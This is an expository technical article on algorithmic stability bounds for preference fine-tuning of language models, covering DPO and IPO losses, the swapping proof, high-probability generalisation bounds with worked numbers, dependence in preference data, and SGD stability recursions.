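# Algorithmic stability bounds for preference fine-tuning of large language models

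## What are preference fine-tuning, the generalisation gap and algorithmic stability?

A training procedure is algorithmically stable if replacing any one example in its training set with another changes the resulting model only slightly, whatever the other examples are. Statisticians study stability because it limits overfitting. A model that hardly depends on any single training example cannot do much better on its training examples than on new ones. Theorists now apply stability to preference fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns from human judgements about which of two responses is better. They hope to use the training procedure alone to guarantee how well the tuned model will do on comparisons outside its training set.

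Preference fine-tuning comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training after pretraining into three methods. Instruction tuning on sample answers teaches the format of question and answer. Preference fine-tuning mostly shapes style, along with other qualities that are easier to recognise than to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, trains on tasks where a program can check the result.

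### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities. The model therefore defines a distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x, which is called a *policy* and written π(y | x). The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning.

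A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to use being busy as an excuse and adds that professors have to deal with it. The labeller prefers the apology. The preferred response is usually written y_w (it "wins") and the other y_l.

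To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise, and nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players from their games. It assumes that each response has a numerical score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a preference depends only on the difference in reward:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

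Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution and picks whichever looks higher. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and DPO depends on this property.

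### From pairs to a tuned policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a number, by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the pairs. The second stage adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over those responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β is the *KL strength*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse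 onto a few high-scoring answers.

For a fixed reward, this second problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. If one response earns 0.2 more reward than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1 but only 1.2 at β = 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes a short proof. Dividing the objective for one prompt by β and collecting the logarithms gives log Z(x) − KL( π ‖ π_opt ). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique maximiser.

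The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. In practice the second stage therefore relies on reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference of two rewards. What remains is the *reward margin*, a name that Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, use for

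m = β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ].

The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + e^(−m)). This is the ordinary logistic regression loss with the margin m as its input. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimises it on a single pair. Azar and colleagues show that if every label in the dataset favours one response over another, the best fit is an infinite margin, with probability zero for the losing response, whatever the strength β of the KL penalty. This can easily happen by chance. If labellers favour a response 80% of the time, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. Real training stops well short of an infinite margin. Azar and colleagues suspect that two-stage RLHF has less of this problem because developers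 regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

Their own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic curve with a squared loss around a finite target:

IPO loss = (m − 1/2)².

In the simplest example there are two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and the first is always preferred. The DPO optimum gives the first response 100% at any β. The IPO optimum gives it 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, so the KL strength still controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

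Published versions of the IPO loss differ by a constant factor. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses the form above, while *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) leaves β out of the log-ratio and sets the target at 1/(2β), which multiplies the loss by 1/β². This rescaling does not move the minimum, but at β = 0.1 it makes every gradient a hundred times larger, and stability bounds depend on gradient size.

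### One pair in numbers

We return to the professor's email, with invented log-probabilities. Because the curt reply is shorter than the polite draft, the reference policy gives it a much higher probability as a whole string.

| | Polite draft (preferred) | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference policy | −60.0 | −25.0 |
| Log-probability, tuned policy | −57.0 | −30.0 |
| Change | +3.0 | −5.0 |

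The two changes differ by 8.0, so with β = 0.1 the reward margin is m = 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that a labeller prefers the polite draft. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.371, down from log 2 = 0.693 before tuning, when the margin was zero.

On the same pair, the IPO loss has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09. The margin has overshot IPO's target of 0.5, so another IPO gradient step on this pair would reduce it towards 0.5, while another DPO step would increase it further. The DPO step shrinks as the margin grows because the gradient contains a factor σ(−m), which has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.31.

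Im and Li count a pair as correctly learned when its margin is positive. The margin measures the change since the reference policy, but the tuned policy in the table still gives the curt reply a log-probability 27 higher than the polite draft's.

### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

Write θ for the parameters of the policy, z for one preference pair and ℓ(θ; z) for the loss on it. The *training loss* is the average over the n pairs in the training set S:

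R_S(θ) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(θ; z_1) + … + ℓ(θ; z_n) ].

The *population loss* R(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh pair from the distribution that produced the training pairs. We can't compute it exactly because we don't know the distribution, but we can estimate it with a held-out test set. The *generalisation gap* is R(θ) − R_S(θ), the population loss minus the training loss. A policy with a training loss of 0.45 and a population loss of 0.52 has a gap of 0.07.

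"The distribution" covers the whole process that produces a pair, including where the prompts come from, which model wrote the responses and who labelled them. The theorems assume that the pairs are independent draws from this distribution. In the standard DPO recipe, the responses come from the reference policy, so a new pair compares two new responses from that policy. The responses that the tuned policy later writes may look quite different.

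A model can have a small generalisation gap and still have a large loss. For example, the reference policy, which has learned nothing from the labels, has a margin of zero and hence a DPO loss of 0.693 on every pair, inside or outside the training set. Its gap is therefore exactly zero.

The original papers define "generalization error" differently. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, use it for the gap, with the opposite sign. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use it for the population loss. Im and Li use it for the share of new pairs whose margin is zero or negative, so a pair with a margin of 0.001 counts as correct even though its DPO loss has barely changed.

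The unit of data can also change. The reward model in RLHF trains on pairs, but the reinforcement learning that follows needs only prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study only that second stage and assume the true reward is known. In their theorems, n is the number of prompts, and the KL-penalised reward on a prompt replaces the loss.

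### Uniform stability

Imagine two training runs. The first uses n preference pairs. The second uses the same pairs except for one, say number 4,117, which a different pair replaces. Both runs start from the same reference policy and follow the same recipe. Now choose any preference pair at all, from either dataset or from neither, and compute the loss of each tuned policy on it. *Uniform stability* is the largest difference anyone could obtain in this way:

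ε_stab = sup E_A[ ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z) ].

A(S) is the policy that algorithm A produces from dataset S. The supremum runs over all datasets S and S′ of size n that differ in one pair, and over all pairs z. The expectation E_A averages over the algorithm's random choices, such as the order in which it visits the pairs.

This definition comes from Hardt and colleagues, who adapted it to randomised training. Bousquet and Elisseeff originally stated it for deterministic algorithms, and they removed an example instead of replacing one. Replacing an example at most doubles the coefficient, since a replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable only if its coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

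Uniform stability is a demanding condition because the supremum covers even datasets that nobody would collect and pairs of gibberish with the wrong label. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker versions, such as hypothesis stability, which averages the change over random datasets and random test examples. Uniform stability implies that the expected generalisation gap is at most ε_stab. For example, if ε_stab is 0.001 and the average training loss is 0.45, the average population loss is at most 0.451, where both averages are over random draws of the training set and the algorithm's own randomness.

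Many older bounds ignore the algorithm and measure the capacity of the model class, often by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A capacity bound has to hold for every function in the class, including those that training would never reach. Bousquet and Elisseeff point to nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new point by a vote among the closest training points, as a case where this approach fails. Its VC dimension is infinite, so the capacity bound gives no guarantee, yet changing one training point affects only the votes near it. Preference tuning looks promising for stability analysis for the same reason. A network with billions of parameters has enormous capacity relative to a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, but a short fine-tuning run from a fixed starting point may not move the parameters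 very far.

In papers on language models, "stability" usually refers to how smoothly training runs and how much tuning it needs, rather than to algorithmic stability. Rafailov and colleagues use it this way when they describe RLHF as often unstable and DPO as stable, and Zeng and colleagues praise the optimiser AdamW for its stability in much the same sense. A run can have a smooth loss curve and still have a large ε_stab if the policy memorises individual preference pairs.

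Stability is also different from agreement between random seeds. If an algorithm ignores its data and tosses a coin to choose between two fixed policies, two seeds disagree half the time, but ε_stab is exactly zero because the data have no influence on the result. Conversely, a deterministic algorithm always returns the same policy on the same data, but may return a very different one after a single pair changes.

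### Notation

The letter β has three meanings in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues use it for KL strength, Hardt and colleagues for the smoothness of the loss, and Bousquet and Elisseeff for the stability coefficient. Azar and colleagues write KL strength as τ, and Li and colleagues write it as λ. Here β always means KL strength, and the other quantities have different letters.

| Symbol | Meaning |
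|---|---|
| n | Number of preference pairs in the training set |
| T | Number of gradient steps |
| α | Step size: one step on the pair z moves θ to θ − α∇ℓ(θ; z) |
| β | KL strength |
| L | Lipschitz constant: ‖∇ℓ(θ; z)‖ ≤ L for all θ and z |
| s | Smoothness constant: ‖∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ′; z)‖ ≤ s‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ, θ′ and z |
| γ | Strong convexity: the loss lies above each of its tangent planes by at least (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², where θ′ is the point of contact |
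| ε_stab | Uniform stability |

If two training runs end with parameters a distance d apart, their losses on any pair differ by at most L·d, where L is the Lipschitz constant. To bound ε_stab, it is therefore enough to bound how far apart the parameters can end up when one training pair is changed. The constants s and γ govern how that distance grows or shrinks at each step. Setting γ = 0 gives plain convexity, which rules out separate local minima. The DPO loss is convex in the margin m, but whether it is convex in θ depends on how the policy maps parameters to log-probabilities.

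## Why does insensitivity to one example limit the generalisation gap?

If leaving out a given training pair would barely change the policy, then training on that pair can't explain much of the policy's low loss on it. Hardt and colleagues turn this idea into a short proof, adapted from Bousquet and Elisseeff.

### The swapping proof

Let S = (z_1, …, z_n) be the training set, and let z′_1, …, z′_n be a second batch of n preference pairs drawn from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect the second batch, which is used only in the proof. Let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z′_i. Every expectation E below averages over both batches and the algorithm's random choices.

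The first line is just the definition of the expected training loss:

E[ R_S(A(S)) ] = (1/n) · Σ_i E[ ℓ(A(S); z_i) ].

The second line exchanges the names of z_i and z′_i in the i-th term. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the exchange changes no expectation:

E[ R_S(A(S)) ] = (1/n) · Σ_i E[ ℓ(A(S^(i)); z′_i) ].

Each term is still the loss on a pair from the policy's own training set, because z′_i belongs to S^(i).

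The third line concerns the population loss. The policy A(S) has never met z′_i, so its expected loss there is its expected loss on fresh data:

E[ R(A(S)) ] = (1/n) · Σ_i E[ ℓ(A(S); z′_i) ].

Now subtract the second line from the third:

E[ R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ] = (1/n) · Σ_i E[ ℓ(A(S); z′_i) − ℓ(A(S^(i)); z′_i) ].

Each bracket compares two policies on the same test pair, and the policies' training sets differ in only one pair. By the definition of uniform stability, the expected difference is at most ε_stab in either direction. The expected generalisation gap therefore lies between −ε_stab and ε_stab.

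Every step before the last is an equality, so the expected gap equals the average amount by which training on a pair lowers the policy's loss on that pair. If an algorithm memorises, with loss 0 on every training pair and loss 1 on every other pair, each bracket equals 1, and so do the expected gap and ε_stab. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that algorithms that only minimise their training loss are poor candidates for this kind of analysis. A stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training errors.

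### From the average training set to a particular one

The swapping proof bounds the average gap over all the training sets that the distribution might produce, but a developer has only one. The average gap can be zero even if the gap is +0.3 on half of the training sets and −0.3 on the other half. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, add that developers usually try several settings and keep the run with the best training result, so a guarantee has to hold when applied to several runs. Developers therefore need a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set and grows only slowly as δ shrinks. In the formulas below, all losses lie between 0 and 1.

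Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained such a bound by treating the gap itself as a function of the n training pairs. If one pair changes, the population loss moves by at most ε_stab. The training loss moves by at most ε_stab + 1/n, where the extra 1/n covers the one term of the average whose test pair has changed. The gap therefore moves by at most c = 2ε_stab + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality covers this situation: a quantity that depends on n independent inputs, none of which can move it by more than c, exceeds its mean by more than c · √(n ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. The mean is at most ε_stab by the swapping proof, so with probability at least 1 − δ

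gap ≤ ε_stab + (2n·ε_stab + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Their own formula has 2 and 4n where this one has 1 and 2n, because their coefficient measures the removal of an example.

The bound's weakness is that it multiplies the stability coefficient, ε_stab, by √n. This is harmless if ε_stab shrinks like 1/n, but if it shrinks only like 1/√n, the bound does not shrink at all. The slower rate matters because it arises in standard convex problems. Feldman and Vondrák point out that in these problems, stronger regularisation or fewer gradient steps make an algorithm more stable but raise its training loss, and that the best compromise has ε_stab near 1/√n.

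Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, explain why the older argument gives a bound that is looser than it needs to be. The gap is close to an average of n contributions, one for each training pair. The expected product of two different pairs' contributions is at most 4ε_stab², so they are nearly uncorrelated. The older argument ignores this, and would give the same bound if the parts of those contributions that depend on the rest of the training set were n copies of a single random variable, and so were all large at the same time.

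Four papers have since removed the waste. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, brought the bound down to a multiple of √((ε_stab + 1/n) · ln(1/δ)). Their 2019 paper made the dependence on ε_stab linear, at the price of two logarithmic factors. It bounds the gap on the full dataset through the gap on smaller datasets, clips extreme values, and repeats the procedure about log n times. Bousquet and colleagues dropped the clipping and summed over successive halvings of the dataset, which left a single factor of ln n, the trace of the number of halvings. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor too, by controlling all the interactions at once instead of level by level. The result is

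gap ≤ C · ( ε_stab · ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

for a fixed constant C.

### What no proof can improve

The second term in this formula is sampling error. Even an algorithm that always returns the same policy has this error, because an average of n losses fluctuates. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that the first term is also necessary, in the sense that some stable algorithms have a gap of order ε_stab + 1/√n with constant probability. They left open whether ε_stab must be multiplied by ln(1/δ). Bousquet and colleagues had built random variables that require this factor, but these variables grew with n, so no learning algorithm with a bounded loss could produce them.

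Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, settled the question. For every sufficiently large n and every ε_stab between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution and a deterministic algorithm with that stability such that

P( gap ≥ c · min{ 1, ε_stab·p + √(p/n) } ) ≥ e^(−p)

for all p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n. With p = ln(1/δ), this is the upper bound again, apart from the constant.

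The algorithm behind this result takes inputs containing an enormous number of features that are fair coin flips and carry no information. Any given feature is exponentially unlikely to come up heads on five eighths of the training examples, but with exponentially many features, the chance that at least one does can be as large as the construction requires. The algorithm searches for such a feature and relies on it slightly more for each additional head, so no single example makes much difference. When such a feature exists, using it lowers the training loss but doesn't help on new data.

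No proof that assumes only uniform stability and a bounded loss can therefore improve the form of the bound. A better bound for a particular optimiser must also use, for example, the curvature of the loss, properties of the data or limits on the representation. Dewasurendra acknowledges how artificial the learner is, and the theorem gives no reason to think that preference tuning behaves this way.

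### A worked example

The values in the table are for n = 60,000 preference pairs, ε_stab = 1/√n ≈ 0.0041 and 95% confidence, so δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0. The third column sets every constant to 1, as people often do for a quick comparison. The last column uses the constants in the published theorems.

| Bound | Form | Constants set to 1 | Published constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | ε_stab · √(n ln(1/δ)) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 1.7 | 2.5 |
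| Feldman and Vondrák (2019) | ε_stab · ln n · ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.64 | unspecified |
| Bousquet and colleagues | ε_stab · ln n · ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.14 | about 18 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | ε_stab · ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.02 | 1.9 |

If 1/√n is the coefficient for removing a pair, as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's original definition, their bound is 4.9 instead of 2.5. Both values are vacuous because the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1 when losses lie between 0 and 1.

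Every number in the last column is vacuous, although the third column appears to show steady progress towards a useful guarantee. The figure of 0.14 is not a guarantee, because with its actual constants that bound is worse than the one from 2002. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen come closest to a useful bound. Applying Markov's inequality to a better-chosen moment in the last step of their proof lowers 1.9 to 1.1, which is still slightly too high.

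At 95% confidence a cruder tool does better. Bousquet and colleagues show that the gap differs by at most 2ε_stab from an average of n contributions, each between −1 and 1, and that the expected product of any two is at most 4ε_stab². The root-mean-square size of the gap is then at most

2ε_stab + √( 4ε_stab² + 1/n ) ≈ 0.017.

Chebyshev's inequality divides this by √δ, which gives 0.077. Uniform stability therefore guarantees, with no hidden constant, that the population loss in this example exceeds the training loss by at most 0.08 with probability 95%.

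The drawback of Chebyshev's bound is that it divides by √δ. A developer who tries 100 settings and wants all 100 bounds to hold at once must lower δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 for each, which raises the bound tenfold to 0.77. The ln(1/δ) term in a logarithmic bound would rise only from 3.0 to 7.6. With the published constants, however, the logarithmic bound is tighter than Chebyshev's only when δ is below about 2 in 100,000, and at n = 60,000 both bounds are already vacuous at much larger values of δ.

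### Weaker kinds of stability

The last equality in the swapping proof uses only the change in loss on the pair that was swapped in, averaged over training sets. That average equals the expected generalisation gap, and a condition on this kind of average is called *on-average stability*. Uniform stability is stronger than the equality requires because it replaces the average with a supremum.

An algorithm's worst-case sensitivity to one example can be much larger than its sensitivity on typical data. Suppose that an algorithm takes 1,001 labels on the same two responses and returns the response that the majority preferred, with a loss of 1 for each label that disagrees with its output. When the labels split 501 to 500, changing one label can reverse the output, so ε_stab = 1. But if labellers prefer one response 80% of the time, the probability of such a close split is below 10^(−70), so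 in practice changing one label does not change the output.

The all-or-nothing loss causes part of the trouble in this example. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that if a loss takes only the values 0 and 1, the uniform stability of a deterministic algorithm is either 0 or 1. This rules out a direct stability bound on the error rate that Im and Li use, which is the share of preference pairs with a zero or negative reward margin. A ramp loss avoids this problem. It is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, then falls in a straight line to 0 at some margin w. If changing one pair can move any reward margin by at most 0.002, then w = 0.5 gives ε_stab = 0.004. The ramp loss is never smaller than the all-or-nothing loss, so a bound on it also covers the error rate. However, it counts pairs with small positive margins as partial errors.

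The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that uniform stability is easy to convert into guarantees because it holds in the worst case over datasets, but that this requirement can be too strong for large nonconvex models.

Hypothesis stability averages the effect of removing an example instead of taking the worst case. For a vote among the five nearest neighbours with 60,000 training examples, it is at most 0.00006, even though removing one neighbour can reverse a close vote. However, it controls the typical size of the gap but not the rare large gaps, so the resulting bound again contains 1/√δ. At 95% confidence, this bound may still be tighter than one based on the worst case. In the worked example, with a stability coefficient of 1/√n for removing a pair, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for a closely related average notion gives a bound of 0.70, while their theorem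 for uniform stability gives 4.9.

The more serious drawback of on-average stability is that its average over datasets depends on the unknown data distribution. A theorist can derive uniform stability from the loss and the training recipe, but on-average stability also requires assumptions about the data or an estimate from retraining the model.

The probability in "high-probability stability" may be over the draw of the data or over the algorithm's randomness. If it is over the data, the loss on the swapped-in pair changes by more than ε with only a small probability η. Since no loss exceeds 1, the expected gap is then at most ε + η.

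The second case concerns random seeds. Hardt and colleagues average over the algorithm's random choices, but a developer usually keeps one run. If training makes n random draws with replacement, the changed pair comes up once on average. In 37% of runs it never comes up, and in about 0.4% it comes up five or more times. Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2025), in *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling*, handle this by fixing the random choices first, so that each sequence of draws has its own uniform stability coefficient. They require that this coefficient exceed c_1 + c_2 · ln(1/δ) with probability at most δ. Feldman and Vondrák observe that for the usual ways of picking batches, the coefficient of stochastic gradient descent stays close to its mean, so the bound for a single run is larger by at most another logarithmic factor.

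### What counts as one example in preference data?

The swapping proof can exchange the names of z_i and z′_i only if the two are interchangeable even given the rest of the training set. Preference data often violate this condition. If a labeller ranks four responses to a prompt, the ranking yields six preference pairs with the same prompt, and each response appears in three of them. The labels also depend on each other, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A fresh pair z′_i would have a new prompt, while z_i shares its prompt with five other pairs in the training set.

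A policy trained on six preference pairs per prompt might do well on any pair whose prompt occurred in training but no better than the reference policy on the rest. Removing one pair would hardly change the loss on that pair, because the policy would still be trained on five others with the same prompt. Stability measured this way on the actual dataset would therefore suggest a small generalisation gap, yet the policy would fail on new prompts. The uniform stability coefficient avoids this problem because its supremum includes datasets with one pair per prompt.

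The proof can be repaired by treating each prompt and all its pairs as a single unit to be replaced. Exchanging k pairs one after another changes any loss by at most k · ε_stab, so the swapping proof gives an expected gap of at most k · ε_stab for pairs on new prompts. If the 60,000 pairs in the worked example come from 10,000 prompts with six pairs each, the stability coefficient rises from 0.0041 to 0.024 and the number of independent units falls to 10,000. The Chebyshev bound grows from 0.077 to 0.44. This may be too pessimistic, since six pairs on the same prompt contain some of the same information. Analysing the replacement of a whole prompt directly could give less than six times the effect of replacing one pair.

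Generalisation to new annotators is harder to bound. Suppose 40 people each label 1,500 of the pairs. The coefficient for replacing one person is then 1,500 · ε_stab, which is above 1 and therefore useless. With only 40 annotators, sampling error alone is large. Even for a policy fixed in advance, the standard 95% bound allows its loss on these annotators to be up to 0.19 below its loss on annotators in general.

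Whether the annotator has to be the sampling unit depends on whose judgements we want to predict. If we want to predict those of a fixed pool of annotators, and each pair goes to a random member of that pool, then pairs labelled by the same person can still be independent draws. But the annotators are the sample if we want to predict the judgements of people outside the pool, so 60,000 labels from 40 annotators give a sample size of 40.

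In real datasets, each annotator may judge many prompts, and several annotators may judge the same prompt. Grouping the data by prompt then leaves groups that share annotators, and grouping by annotator leaves groups that share prompts, so the groups are dependent either way. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, treat prompts, response pairs and groups of annotators as separate sources of variation in the preference loss. They are concerned that good average performance can hide systematic failure on particular prompts or for particular annotators.

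### The theory of pairwise learning

There is a separate stability theory for *pairwise learning*, and the name invites confusion with preference pairs. In pairwise learning the data are n independent single examples, and the loss compares two of them. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning*, give several cases. One is training a classifier to score positive examples above negative ones. Another is metric learning, which fits a measure of distance that puts examples of the same class close together. The training loss averages over all pairs:

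R_S(θ) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ℓ(θ; z_i, z_j).

With 60,000 examples there are about 1.8 billion pairs, and each example appears in 59,999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the swapping proof to pairs. Turning a training pair into a fresh pair takes two replacements, one for each member. Each replacement changes the expected loss by at most ε_stab, so the expected gap is at most 2ε_stab.

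Zhou and colleagues handle the sampling error with a classical technique. They shuffle the examples and match the first half with the second, which gives n/2 independent pairs. Averaging over all possible shuffles gives exactly the average over all pairs, so in the bound the 1.8 billion pairs count as about 30,000 independent ones. The bounds of Yang and colleagues also shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, not the much larger number of pairs.

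This theory would suit a dataset in which raters score many independently sampled responses to one prompt, and the loss runs over all the comparisons that the scores imply. Each example would then be one response with its score. The theory does not suit the standard DPO dataset, where the responses are already paired and each pair has its own prompt and label. In that dataset, each preference pair is one example, n is the number of pairs, and the ordinary swapping proof applies with ε_stab instead of 2ε_stab. A developer also could not create more pairs by matching responses across prompts, because the term β log Z(x) cancels from the reward margin only when both responses answer the same prompt.

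Datasets with several ranked responses per prompt fall in between. The comparisons within a prompt can form an all-pairs average, but the prompts are still the independent units.

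## How does one changed preference pair spread through gradient training?

Finding a value for ε_stab requires following the training procedure step by step, which Hardt and colleagues did for stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD picks one preference pair at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that pair, and subtracts α times the gradient from the parameters. Real fine-tuning runs use more complex optimisers, but the argument is easiest to follow for plain SGD.

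### The growth recursion

Suppose two training runs start from the same reference policy, on datasets that differ only in pair 4,117. Uniform stability compares averages over the algorithm's random choices, so the proof can use the same draws for both runs. If the first run picks pair 12 at some step, so does the second. The distance d_t between the two parameter vectors after t steps starts at zero and stays there until the runs first draw pair 4,117.

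With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs train on the same pair z. If their parameters θ and θ′ already differ, their gradients may differ too, and the step turns the difference θ − θ′ into

(θ − θ′) − α( ∇ℓ(θ; z) − ∇ℓ(θ′; z) ).

The effect depends on curvature. In one dimension with constant curvature h, the gradients differ by h(θ − θ′), so the step multiplies the distance by |1 − αh|. In a valley, where h is positive, the runs move closer together unless the step is too large. On a hilltop, where h is negative, they move apart. In general, a step on a shared pair multiplies the distance by at most an *expansion factor* η:

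| Shape of the loss | Step size | Expansion factor η |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | any | 1 + αs |
| Smooth and convex | α ≤ 2/s | 1 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | α ≤ 1/s | 1 − αγ |

With probability 1/n, the draw lands on the changed pair and the runs train on different data. Each run moves by at most αL, which adds at most 2αL to the distance. Together the two cases give

E[d_{t+1}] ≤ η · E[d_t] + 2αL/n.

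Using mini-batches does not change this recursion. A batch of b pairs contains the changed pair with probability b/n, but averaging over the batch divides that pair's effect by b. T therefore counts parameter updates, regardless of batch size.

### Convex and strongly convex losses

For a convex loss η = 1, so the additions simply accumulate. Multiplying the final distance by L turns it into a difference in loss, which gives the first theorem of Hardt and colleagues. If the loss on every pair is convex, s-smooth and L-Lipschitz in θ, and no step size exceeds 2/s, then

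ε_stab ≤ (2L²/n) · (α_1 + … + α_T).

K passes with a constant step size α take T = Kn steps, so the bound is 2KL²α. The number of pairs, n, cancels because a larger dataset makes each draw less likely to select the changed pair but adds proportionally more steps to each pass. The bound therefore improves with more data only if the step size shrinks. With α = 1/√n, it becomes 2KL²/√n, a rate too slow for the older high-probability bounds to be useful.

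Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, showed that this dependence on n and on the step sizes cannot be improved. They used quadratic losses, for which the effect of the changed example has an exact formula. If the loss has no curvature in the direction where the two versions of the example differ, later steps do not shrink the gap between the runs, and each use of the example adds its full effect. Zhang and colleagues also note that in practice, performance on new data does not usually deteriorate as training continues, although the bound would allow it.

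For a strongly convex loss, every step shrinks the existing distance by a factor 1 − αγ, so the effect of early encounters fades. The distance stops growing once the shrinkage, αγ · d, balances the addition, 2αL/n. This happens at d = 2L/(γn), so

ε_stab ≤ 2L²/(γn),

whatever the number of steps. The theorem requires a constant step size of at most 1/s. It also requires the algorithm to project the parameters back into a bounded region after each step, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit and no finite L would cover the whole space. Zhang and colleagues found losses for which ε_stab is at least 1/(16γn), so the 1/n rate cannot improve either.

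Adding a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² makes a convex loss strongly convex, but a penalty large enough to help also raises the training loss of the solution. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that γ of order 1/n⁴ can be enough for a 1/n bound on average stability, provided the training inputs vary sufficiently in every direction they span. However, their theorem also limits the step size to a multiple of γ, so a run with γ this small would need on the order of n⁴ steps to move far from its starting point.

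### Non-convex losses with a constant step size

Without convexity, even the steps on shared pairs can push the runs apart, and the expansion factor is 1 + αs. An addition made at step t then grows by this factor at every later step. Summing the geometric series gives

E[d_T] ≤ (2αL/n) · [ 1 + (1 + αs) + … + (1 + αs)^(T−1) ] = (2L/(ns)) · ( (1 + αs)^T − 1 ),

and therefore

ε_stab ≤ (2L²/(ns)) · ( (1 + αs)^T − 1 ).

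For small steps, (1 + αs)^T is close to e^(αsT), so the bound depends mainly on the product of the smoothness constant s and the total step size αT. When this product is small, the formula reduces to the convex bound, 2L²αT/n. Once the product is well above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The table shows this growth for n = 60,000, L = 1 and αT = 1, where the convex bound is 0.000033.

| Product αsT | Multiple of the convex bound | Bound on ε_stab |
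|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.000035 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.000057 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 0.073 |
| 15 | 218,000 | 7.3 |

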